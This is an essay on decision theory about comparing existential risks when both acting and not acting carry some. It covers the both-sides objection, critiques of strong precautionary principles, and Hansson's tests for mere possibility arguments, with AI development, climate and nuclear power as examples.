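# Comparing existential risks when every option carries some

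## The objection and what it leaves undecided

Comparing existential risks means asking which of several options is least likely to end humanity or permanently ruin its future, when every option carries some risk. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It comes up whenever one person opposes a policy because it might end humanity and another replies that rejecting the policy might do so too.

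The social theorist Jon Elster gives an example in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). Suppose a plausible model of the atmosphere shows global warming driving humanity extinct unless people burn far less fossil fuel. The probability may be small, or nobody may be able to put a figure on it, but the possibility is in some sense "real". It seems to follow that people should cut fossil fuels drastically, whatever good the fuels do, because no finite gain can outweigh a real possibility of extinction. Elster then adds a plausible socioeconomic model in which the cuts cause a global economic collapse, the collapse leads to nuclear war, and the war brings on a nuclear winter (a long cooling under the smoke of burning cities) that kills everyone. He asks what we should do when faced with both models.

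The socioeconomic model does not refute the atmospheric one, and warming is still just as dangerous. But existential risk, which was the reason for cutting fossil fuels, is now also a reason not to cut them. Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet, has a similar problem if there could be many rival gods. The both-sides objection, as this report calls this kind of reply, is that an existential risk cannot count against an option because the alternatives carry existential risk too.

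### The terms of the comparison

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future's potential value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only a premature end can matter to a decision. Some disasters would also be about as bad as extinction while leaving survivors, such as a nuclear war after which people live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. How much of the future's value an event must destroy is a matter of judgement. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90% but finds 50% reasonable too.

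Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the figure means little until one says which option it describes and over what period. Two forecasters can disagree merely because they have different circumstances in mind, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, for instance different time horizons or different safeguards. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a case where the choice of option changes the answer completely. Somebody might tolerate a 2% risk of catastrophe from the release of one AI model. If the same tolerance covers every later model from every company, humanity is more likely extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. (With independent risks of 2% each, the total passes one half at the 35th release.)

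The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 units in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving it has an expected value of 6, so the walker should leave it. Rain is possible in both cases, but the right choice depends on how likely it is.

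Leaving the umbrella at home is an option in this example, with its own outcomes and expected value. Not acting is also an option in larger decisions. The risk of acting is the probability of existential catastrophe if people take the proposed action. The risk of not acting is the probability of existential catastrophe if they do not take it, given whatever happens instead, including how other people respond. If one country declines to build a weapon and a rival therefore builds it first, the danger from the rival's weapon is part of the risk of not acting.

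Environmental regulators already work this way with ordinary harms. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives to any major project. If one alternative is to do nothing, the agency must analyse the environmental damage that inaction would cause.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this idea to AI far more capable than any human. He writes that people must choose among different risky paths, with no safe baseline available. He compares this to the choice facing a heart patient considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient will very probably survive any given day, but the daily risks add up. The operation concentrates a larger risk in one afternoon and offers many more years of life if it goes well. The patient therefore has to consider the risk of going without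 surgery as well as the risk of having it.

### Three claims under one objection

So far the both-sides objection looks sound. The trouble is that people who raise it may be claiming any of three things, and they often do not say which:

- Both risks are above zero.
- Both risks are equal.
- The risk of not acting is larger than the risk of acting.

Both risks are nearly always above zero. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander extends the point to every technology, supposing that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001% chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody. Staying on the kerb or refusing to vaccinate does not reduce the risk to zero either.

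A claim that holds for almost any pair of options cannot help anyone choose between them. It fits all of these cases (the figures are invented):

| Risk of acting | Risk of not acting | Both above zero? | Option with less existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | Yes | Not acting |
| 0.1% | 20% | Yes | Acting |
| 5% | 5% | Yes | Neither |

In the top row, acting is 200 times as dangerous as not acting, and in the next row the ratio is reversed. Someone who knows only that neither figure is zero can't tell which row describes the world. The objection should still lead a person who had put the risk of not acting at exactly zero to raise that estimate, but it doesn't show by how much.

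Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Fallacy of Gray* describes the general mistake of concluding that all greys are the same shade because nothing is purely black or white. It is uncertain whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and also uncertain whether the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, but nobody should treat these uncertainties as similar. Yudkowsky writes, "that which I cannot eliminate may be well worth reducing". Likewise, if no option brings existential risk to zero, people can still prefer the option that brings it lower.

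Equality is a much stronger claim. If acting and not acting were equally likely to end in existential catastrophe, and the catastrophes were equally bad, existential risk would not affect the decision, which would depend on the options' ordinary advantages and disadvantages. Sometimes there is a good argument for equality. In Greaves's example, helping somebody across a road might change which people are later born and so bring about a permanent dictatorship a century later. Not helping might do so just as easily. Nobody can predict either outcome, and nothing known about the two options makes one seem riskier, so it is reasonable to treat the risks as equal.

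Elster's example has no such symmetry. Each side has its own definite mechanism, and the two are unrelated. Fuel cuts would have to lead to economic collapse, then nuclear war, then nuclear winter, then extinction. If each of these four steps had one chance in ten of following from the one before, the whole chain would have one chance in ten thousand. For the two risks to be equal, the atmospheric model would have to yield exactly the same figure, which could happen only by coincidence. Having a plausible story on each side is no evidence that the stories are equally probable, and neither is being unable to say which is more probable. A person may have no idea which of two strangers is taller without having any reason to believe that they are the same height.

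The claim that not acting is riskier would bear most on the choice, because it would favour acting, at least as far as existential risk is concerned. It also needs the most evidence, since it requires some estimate of both risks and of the difference between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made roughly this case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in 2023. Aaronson gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity. Even before AI, Aaronson had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, from nuclear war, climate change, ecological collapse or something else. Aaronson concluded that AI research should proceed, with extreme caution.

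This comparison has the right form because it puts a number on each side, but its conclusion depends heavily on the words "perhaps higher". If AI is exactly as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, existential risk gives no reason to proceed, and the case has to rest on AI's other benefits. The high figure for the other dangers is not enough by itself either, because only the part of that danger that AI would remove counts in its favour. Aaronson also admits that such estimates may ultimately rest on made-up numbers.

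Aaronson offered mainly figures, but Bostrom has explained how AI might lower the total risk. In a 2023 interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said it might be better to face advanced AI before any revolution in synthetic biology or nanotechnology. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive three dangers in turn. If AI comes first and goes well, it could deal with the other two, so the total risk might be lower. Mowshowitz agrees that humanity will face other existential risks and that AI could help prevent them. Mowshowitz says the remaining question is how much risk from AI is worth accepting for that help, and considers the current risk far too high. A reader's comment on the post adds that most of the other dangers have remedies that are not existential risks themselves, such as settlements away from Earth, so AI should get credit only for the protection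 it adds beyond those remedies. None of them disputes that AI and the other dangers all carry some existential risk. They disagree about how large those risks are, and settling that requires evidence.

### Risks that only seem to be on the other side

Two kinds of danger can make the risk of not acting look larger than it is. One is background risk, which is existential risk that stays the same whichever option people choose. Adrian Kent's paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, prompted by worries that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, examines the argument that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces, such as a large asteroid impact. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk and reports that many thoughtful people find some version of it reasonable, while many equally thoughtful people find it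 entirely irrational.

The arithmetic supports the sceptics. Suppose that asteroids pose a 1% risk over some period and that an experiment would add 0.01 percentage points. The total risk is then 1.01% with the experiment and 1% without it. The asteroid risk is present either way, so it cannot make the experiment the safer option. It would matter if the experiment helped to deflect asteroids. Kent also makes the moral point that people do not normally think unavoidable natural risks justify wilfully imposing avoidable ones on others.

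The other kind of danger is a grave harm that is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die of ageing or something else. This is true and may be a serious reason to want the technology. But humanity would survive those deaths through later generations, so they are not part of the risk of not acting as defined above. Bostrom also mentions an ongoing existential risk that looks set to grow, which is part of it. His paper models the life expectancy of people alive today and expressly leaves the interests of future generations for other work. Häggström attacks that restriction at length in *Full speed ahead!*, but agrees with Bostrom that one should weigh the pros and cons of any action.

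### What the objection achieves

The both-sides objection establishes that shared ground. It defeats any argument that counts the risks on only one side. "This might end humanity" describes only one option, and a choice needs at least two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls preference a "comparative attitude" because to prefer an option is to find it more desirable or choice-worthy than another. Precautionary principles call for measures against a serious threat before it is scientifically established. The objection is also a problem for these principles whenever the measures bring a serious threat of their own.

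Counting the risks on only one side has done real damage. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They counted meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, but left out the coal, oil and gas that people would burn instead of uranium. Aaronson argues that they therefore helped create today's climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but denies that the lesson automatically applies to other cases. He imagines Osama bin Laden opening a laboratory to make a supervirus, and protesting that exaggerated fear of progress has killed more people than progress ever did. The right answer is to point out who he is and what he is making. If people have neglected the risks on one side in the past, that is a reason to examine that side properly, but the facts of the case may still weigh heavily against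 acting.

The objection also applies to someone who lists the dangers of delay but never estimates the dangers of going ahead, which is the same mistake the opponents of nuclear power made.

### Steps of a sound comparison

Choosing the option with the highest expected value is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but a companion entry on its rivals, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists infinite value and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. Both arise readily when the stakes are the whole human future, so a comparison of existential risks takes more than a calculation:

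1. State the options and the period, and describe what would happen under each option, including what other people would do if the proposed action did not go ahead.
2. Decide which of the claimed risks have enough evidence behind them to enter the comparison, and set aside background risk.
3. Estimate the risk of acting and the risk of not acting, and calculate which is lower and by how much.
4. Check whether the argument treats the stakes as infinite, because then any probability above zero can swamp everything else.
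5. Where the evidence does not support single numbers, settle on a way of choosing that can do without them.
6. Ask whether a risk that people cause should weigh more than an equal risk that they leave in place.
7. Set the remaining difference in existential risk against the ordinary costs and benefits of each option.

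## Why forbidding every possible catastrophe forbids every option

The both-sides objection does refute one kind of argument. Some people hold that nobody should take an action that could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. Their rule doesn't depend on how large a risk is, so they cannot answer the objection by pointing out that the risk on one side is larger.

The rule is an extreme precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the appeal of such principles partly to cases such as asbestos, where people disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Writers on the subject usually start from two statements. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible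 damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further by calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how the harm would occur.

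### Manson's catastrophe principle

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all such statements share a structure, which Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set out and build on. It has three parts:

- The damage condition describes the harm that the activity might do.
- The knowledge condition states how well established the link between the activity and the harm must be.
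- The remedy is what people should do if the activity meets both conditions.

In the Wingspread Statement, the damage condition is any harm to health or the environment, the knowledge condition is a threat that scientists need not fully understand, and the remedy is an unspecified precaution. Changing any of the three produces a different principle, such as one whose remedy is a ban, a regulation or funding for research into alternatives.

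Manson's "catastrophe principle" calls for precaution against any catastrophic harm that is epistemically possible, meaning that nothing anyone knows rules it out. This is the weakest possible knowledge condition. Manson objects that, for all anyone knows, the precaution might also lead to catastrophe in the long run. In Manson's example, which Matthew Rendall (2017) repeats in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions end in nuclear war, much as they do in Elster's example. Turner and Hartzell note that this objection parallels the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

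The contradiction takes only a few steps. Suppose the remedy is to give up the dangerous option, and apply the principle to a choice between acting and not acting:

1. For all anyone knows, acting could end in existential catastrophe.
2. The principle therefore requires people not to act.
3. For all anyone knows, not acting could also end in existential catastrophe.
4. The principle therefore requires people not to refrain from acting.
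5. Nobody can obey both requirements, because a person who does not act is refraining.

The argument doesn't depend on how likely each catastrophe is. It rules out both options if acting has one chance in three of ending humanity and not acting has one chance in a trillion, and it still does if those figures are swapped. Adding a compromise doesn't help, since people can always imagine some way for it to end in catastrophe.

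Anyone who wants to keep a precautionary principle has to block one of these steps. They could demand stronger evidence than mere possibility, so that step 1 or step 3 fails. They could apply the principle to the proposed action but exempt the precaution, which blocks step 4. Or they could change the remedy so that a danger doesn't automatically lead to a prohibition.

### Paralysis and the paradox of precaution

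The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar argument against principles that people have actually proposed. Sunstein does not object to weak ones such as Rio's, since people buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts without being certain of a fire or a crash, and it would be foolish to make governments wait until they are certain of harm. Sunstein objects to a strong principle that any possible danger to people or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. Regulation creates risks of its own, and so does doing nothing, so the principle forbids both and everything in between. Sunstein later restated the argument in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, writing that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

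Some official and campaigning language is this strong. Sunstein cites a 1990s conference on European seas, which declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. The president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that decision-makers should prevent any activity that carries an uncertain risk of significant damage until science shows that the damage will not occur.

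Sunstein argues that such principles forbid everything, and that many people still find them helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. They tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as dangerous, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease. A strong principle gives clear guidance on either danger as long as people ignore the risks of the precaution itself.

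The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm describe the same problem in medicine in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (2002). They are responding to Walter Glannon, who had urged a pause before the broad use of life-extending technology. One of Glannon's examples is the gene variant behind sickle cell disease. Two copies cause the disease, but a single copy protects against malaria, so removing the variant might do harm. Harris and Holm reply that thousands of people would go on dying of sickle cell disease during the pause. The pause therefore causes the kind of harm that was supposed to justify it, and they call this "the paradox of precaution".

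They also describe a second kind of paralysis, which doesn't depend on any danger from the precaution. Large field trials seem sensible before farmers grow a genetically modified crop commercially. But the trials carry some theoretical risk, so the principle forbids them, and for the same reason it forbids small trials and then laboratory work. Nobody ever gathers the evidence that would show whether the danger is real. This regress is easier to stop than the paradox, because a few plants in a laboratory usually pose much less danger than a million hectares of them. A principle that applies only to grave harms could allow the early experiments and still forbid commercial planting.

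The principle Harris and Holm attack requires measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", even where the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. They describe it as fairly weak, and suggest that if it fails, every stronger one fails too. But Rio's principle is weaker. It covers only cost-effective measures and rules out only one excuse for postponing them, so the paradox does not apply to it.

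Critics answer this with what Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the dilemma objection. They say that weak principles are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong principles are incoherent. People who want to halt research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes face this dilemma. A principle strong enough to require the halt also forbids it, since the abandoned research might have prevented some other catastrophe. A principle as weak as Rio's avoids the contradiction but does not by itself support a halt. The case for a halt therefore needs more than a principle, but it could still succeed if there is strong evidence that one of these technologies is more dangerous than going without it.

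### Demanding better evidence

The most obvious repair is to strengthen the knowledge condition so that a threat counts only if it has some scientific support. Harris and Holm suspect that precautionary principles appeal to people who confuse what is logically possible, such as a flying pig, with what could really happen. The stronger condition would exclude many of the scenarios that produce the contradiction, and Rendall thinks it would exclude most of them. Climate change would still count because its mechanism is well understood and there are good reasons to believe that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall finds similar support for only a few other apocalyptic threats, notably nuclear war.

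The objection that Sunstein attacks a principle any risk at all can trigger is only partly fair. To avoid absurdity, he requires "a certain threshold of scientific plausibility", but that threshold is minimal, and a higher one would make paralysis rarer.

A strong principle forbids both options whenever both risks are above its threshold, even if one risk is a thousand times the other. Sunstein's argument therefore doesn't depend on the two risks being about equal, though it may seem to assume that they usually are. One risk is often much larger, but the difference matters only under a rule that takes size into account.

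Elster's example is harder to resolve if researchers find equally good evidence for both of his models, and each model gives a 3% chance of extinction, one if people keep burning fossil fuels and the other if they make drastic cuts. Neither threat is then a mere possibility. Steel observes that an evidence threshold doesn't solve this, because the principle contradicts itself whenever the harmful effects of the precaution also pass the threshold.

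A threshold has trouble with unequal risks as well. Take a principle that forbids any option with an existential risk above 2% (all the figures are invented):

| Risk of acting | Risk of not acting | What the principle forbids | Option with less existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | Acting | Not acting |
| 3% | 3% | Both | Neither |
| 3% | 30% | Both | Acting |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | Neither | Not acting |

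The principle picks out the safer option only in the top row, where the threshold happens to fall between the two risks. In the third row, it forbids an option that would cut the risk of extinction by nine tenths, because the remaining tenth is still above the threshold. In the last row, it permits an option 19 times as dangerous as the alternative.

It is also unclear where to set the threshold for evidence. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a precautionary principle requires, the less it applies to cases of scientific uncertainty, which are the cases people wanted it for.

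### Keeping the precaution out of view

According to Steel, the philosopher Per Sandin would block the contradiction at a different step. Sandin holds that a precaution is always against a particular danger, which depends on the context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, they are a precaution against infection, even though heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria. If the principle applies only to the danger of infection, it gives one instruction, so there is no contradiction.

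Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious effect of their own proposal when deciding. A hospital deciding when surgeons should prescribe antibiotics ought to consider resistance. In *Reply to Sandin* (2006), Holm also denies that attention to context removes the paradox, and adds that treaties often define the context very broadly. The 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea calls for preventive measures when there is reason to assume that a substance may create hazards to human health, harm marine life, damage amenities or interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea. Almost any precaution at sea would affect something on that list.

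With two existential threats the results are worse. In the strengthened version of Elster's example, people meeting to discuss the climate would conclude that fossil fuels must be cut, and people meeting to discuss economic collapse would conclude that they must not be. Both groups would have followed the principle correctly, so the decision would depend on who set the agenda.

### Proportionate precautions

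Steel's own answer starts from proportionality, the idea that a precaution should correspond to the size of the risk. Steel thinks this idea is the key to the problem, but that existing statements of it are too vague. A ban is only one possible precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up an activity from making its harmful effect less likely, limiting the damage, and repairing the damage afterwards, though repair is no use against extinction because nobody would be left to do it. A milder precaution than a ban can also have harmful effects, and these may be enough to trigger the principle again.

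To be consistent, a standard must not forbid the precaution it recommends. In the third row of the table, acting carries a 3% risk and not acting a 30% risk. A standard that forbids any risk above 2% is inconsistent here, because it requires acting to avoid the 30% risk but also forbids acting because of the 3% risk. A 10% standard is consistent, because it forbids only not acting. The same is true of any standard between 3% and 30%, and of no standard outside that range. People therefore have to compare the two risks before they can choose a standard that works.

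The requirement also deals sensibly with two equal risks. If each option carries a 3% risk, any standard that recommends one of them also rules it out, so the principle recommends neither. But it doesn't forbid both. Existential risk gives no reason to prefer either option, so people can decide on ordinary costs and benefits. If somebody then proposes gradual cuts in fossil fuels with a 1% risk, a 2% standard will recommend the cuts and exclude the two extremes.

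Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner's restricted form of it avoids the contradiction because, as Steel describes it, it applies only where the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe. It therefore gives no guidance when every option might end in catastrophe.

### Peterson's inconsistency result

Despite its title, the philosopher Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) gives a formal argument for a different result from the contradiction that Manson and Sunstein describe. Thomas Boyer-Kassem sets out Peterson's argument and disputes it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

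Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal ones and assumes that people can rank how likely they are without assigning numbers. The weakest principle in Peterson's paper is roughly that if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Because this principle compares the risks of the two acts, it does not forbid both options in Elster's example. If the two risks are equal, it gives no instruction.

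Peterson shows that the principle conflicts with the combination of three other requirements on rational preference. The first two, which are standard, are that people should be able to rank all their options consistently and should not prefer an option if another is at least as good whatever happens. The third, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition, is that if an option's ordinary prospects get somewhat worse, there must be some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome that would exactly make up for it.

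Boyer-Kassem illustrates the condition with numbers adapted from Steel. A gamble has four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 makes it better by the same amount. Together, the changes leave the expected value at zero, so a person who judges by expected value will be indifferent between the original gamble and the new one. But if −10 counts as fatal, the changes reduce the chance of a fatal result from 25% to 15%. If that difference is sufficient, Peterson's principle requires the person to prefer the new gamble, which contradicts their indifference.

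The conflict is between always giving priority to a lower chance of catastrophe and sometimes accepting a higher chance in exchange for other benefits. People who would accept no ordinary benefit in return for a noticeable increase in existential risk can keep the principle and reject the condition, while those who would accept such an increase for a large enough benefit can do the opposite. Both positions are consistent, and both require finding out which option is more dangerous.

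One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that Peterson assumes too much information. People can rank the outcomes of an act only if they know what the possible outcomes are, and many writers think precaution matters most when they don't. When chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) came into use, nobody had considered that they might destroy the ozone layer. Another objection is that the Archimedean condition begs the question, because the idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to compensate for them.

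The remaining objection is that Peterson's principle compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. For illustration, suppose the first method would kill the repair team in just one situation, with a probability of 20%, and the second would kill them in any of ten different situations, each with a probability of 5%. The principle compares 20% with 5% and favours the second method, although its total risk is 50%. An existential risk may likewise be spread over many separate routes to catastrophe, so somebody who compares only the most vivid route on each side can easily choose the more dangerous option.

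*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Rush Stewart, 2024) extends Peterson's results to cases with much less information. People may be unable to say which of two events is more likely, or which of two outcomes is better, as long as they have some way of picking out the acceptable options from any set. The paper also replaces the Archimedean condition with a far weaker one. It requires only that there be at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic, where the option with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. This directly contradicts the principle, which holds that such an option is never acceptable.

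This answers much of the complaint about trade-offs. A defender of the principle can no longer object only to exact compensation or to ranking every outcome on one scale, but must deny that even one such pair exists. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe could still deny it. Stewart's answer about unknown outcomes is less complete. The list of outcomes may be provisional and vague, but Stewart doubts that a precautionary principle has any interesting use without one. Stewart seems right about the principle, but requiring a list would not have put damage to the ozone layer on it.

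Stewart also generalises Peterson's result about a cruder principle, under which two options are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose that two policies each carry a 3% existential risk, but the first will probably make people prosperous and the second will probably leave them poor. Under the crude principle, the policies are equally acceptable, but anyone who cares about prosperity will prefer the first. Stewart notes that a defender of precaution may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases. A principle that includes them gives a sensible answer when the existential risks are equal.

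### Principles that compare

Some official versions of precaution already tell people to consider the effects of both acting and not acting. The European Commission's 2000 guidance, which Sunstein finds generally sensible, calls for examining the benefits and costs of each. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a regulation. Even the Wingspread Statement, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires people to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The philosopher David Resnik's version, in the same article, recommends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and treats proportionality to the threat as one sign that a measure is reasonable.

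None of these can give an answer until somebody has judged how plausible or how large the dangers are. The same is true of a much older rule from Hans Jonas, whom Turner and Hartzell credit with an early version of the precautionary principle. Jonas wrote that people should heed the prophecy of doom more than the prophecy of bliss, but Turner and Hartzell complain that he does not say how much more. When each option has its own prophecy of doom, Jonas's rule does not favour either option, and people have to ask which prophecy has better evidence.

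## Which claimed risks belong in the comparison

People need a way to decide which predicted catastrophes to consider before they compare the evidence for them. Almost any action could cause a social conflict, and a social conflict could grow into a war, so anyone who wants a catastrophe to weigh against someone else's can easily invent one.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the example of war to show that the supply of such stories is unlimited. He calls the reasoning behind them a mere possibility argument, because it draws its conclusion from the bare fact that an option could lead to some outcome. His subject was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, at a time when nobody knew which of the feared or hoped-for devices would ever work. The argument has two forms:

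- **Negative:** A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so people should not do A. For example, nanotechnology could lead to mind control, so nobody should develop it.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B, and B would be good, so people should do A. For example, nanotechnology could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries, so somebody should develop it.

Under Manson's catastrophe principle, every negative argument of this kind succeeds if B is catastrophic, so the principle forbids everything. But rejecting all such arguments would also be a mistake. In one of Hansson's examples, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He should listen, even though there is no reason to believe that it is.

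Hansson compares this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, on the grounds that they might turn out to be highly toxic after many years of use. He finds this proposal much less persuasive because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Both dangers are mere possibilities, but the visitor only has to give up a joke to heed the warning, while stopping the research could deprive patients of a cure.

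Sometimes people can estimate how likely a risk is, rather than only showing that it is possible. Hansson imagines someone warning a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that newspapers report the same about eggs, meat and milk, and that nobody can give up everything. This is the both-sides objection on a small scale. The first speaker answers that the dangers from food are quite uncertain, while scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early. The smoker's reply fails because there is a figure for smoking and none for the foods. For technologies that don't exist yet, there may be no such figure, and Hansson proposes two tests for these cases.

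### The two tests

The test of alternative effects keeps the same action and looks for an opposite outcome. It defeats a negative argument if two things are true:

1. The action could also lead to a good outcome that is no less plausible than the bad one.
2. Achieving the good outcome matters at least as much as avoiding the bad one.

Likewise, a hoped-for benefit does not justify an action if it is at least as plausible that the action would do equal or greater harm.

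Brain implants that could control people's behaviour might also let disabled people move and feel again. Hansson's longer example is insect-sized flying robots. Armies might use them to attack, but governments might equally use them to gather intelligence, and reliable intelligence on both sides might make war less likely. A critic can answer that terrorists could also attack with them, and a defender can reply that the robots would leave terrorists fewer places to hide. Hansson does not say which side has the stronger case, but he values the test because it leads people to examine the argument and its assumptions carefully.

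The test of alternative causes takes away the action and asks whether something as bad might happen anyway. It defeats a negative argument under these conditions:

1. Without the action, some bad outcome is no less plausible than the original bad outcome is with it.
2. Avoiding that outcome matters at least as much as avoiding the original one.

If the two outcomes are the same, the second condition holds automatically. Some critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology would probably create such a divide, including one funded instead of nanotechnology. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology, and nobody knows which is more likely to succeed. This hope is therefore a reason to fund research in general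 but not nanotechnology in particular.

The both-sides objection has the same form as this second test. The objection meets the second condition because the outcomes on the two sides are about equally bad. But people who raise it often leave out the first condition, that the catastrophe is no less plausible if nobody acts. Without that condition, the objection does not defeat the original argument.

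If the rival outcome matters only as much as the original one, even a complete reply to an argument against an action just cancels the reason against acting, without supplying a reason to act. Hansson sets out the tests as if defeating the argument showed that people should take the action, but he corrects this in a note.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Two possibilities can be hard to tell apart because the evidence for them is the same, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness in *Cluelessness*, or because the evidence differs and nobody knows how to weigh it, which she calls complex cluelessness.

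Greaves's example of helping someone across a road is a case of simple cluelessness, because every story about the distant effects of helping has an exact counterpart about not helping.

Such effects drop out of a calculation of expected value. Take two possible futures, E₁ and E₂, with values V(E₁) and V(E₂). Let p be the probability that acting would lead to E₁ and not acting to E₂. Since the stories are exact counterparts, the probability of the reverse is also p. The effect on the difference in expected value between acting and not acting is therefore:

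p × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p × [V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

The result is zero even if one of the futures is an existential catastrophe. The effects need not actually cancel out. Greaves points out that if an act sets off a long series of independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many effects typically give a total about ten times as large. One option will probably turn out much better than the other, but nobody can know which, so the effects cannot guide the choice.

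This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and applying it everywhere does lead to contradictions. For example, the chance that a book taken from an unfamiliar shelf is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten separate colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs restrictions, though nobody yet knows exactly what they are, and that it is clearly right in some cases, such as the toss of an unexamined coin. Exact counterparts are another such case.

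In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect each of two options to have the better long-term effects, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators rank it highly because of the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and the effects of that on everybody else may be far larger than the benefit to the children. Some argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. These arguments rest on different evidence, so they are not symmetrical. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires people to think a claim 50% likely whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

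The both-sides objection often treats complex cluelessness as if it were simple. People who raise it say that nobody knows whether acting or not acting is more dangerous, and conclude that existential risk cancels out. A quick way to check whether it does is to swap the options in each story. In Elster's example, drastic cuts in fossil fuels would then overheat the planet, and burning fuel freely would cause an economic collapse through lack of fuel. Neither story is as plausible as the original, so the risks are not exact counterparts and both belong in the comparison. If the evidence doesn't support a single probability for each, people may have to use ranges.

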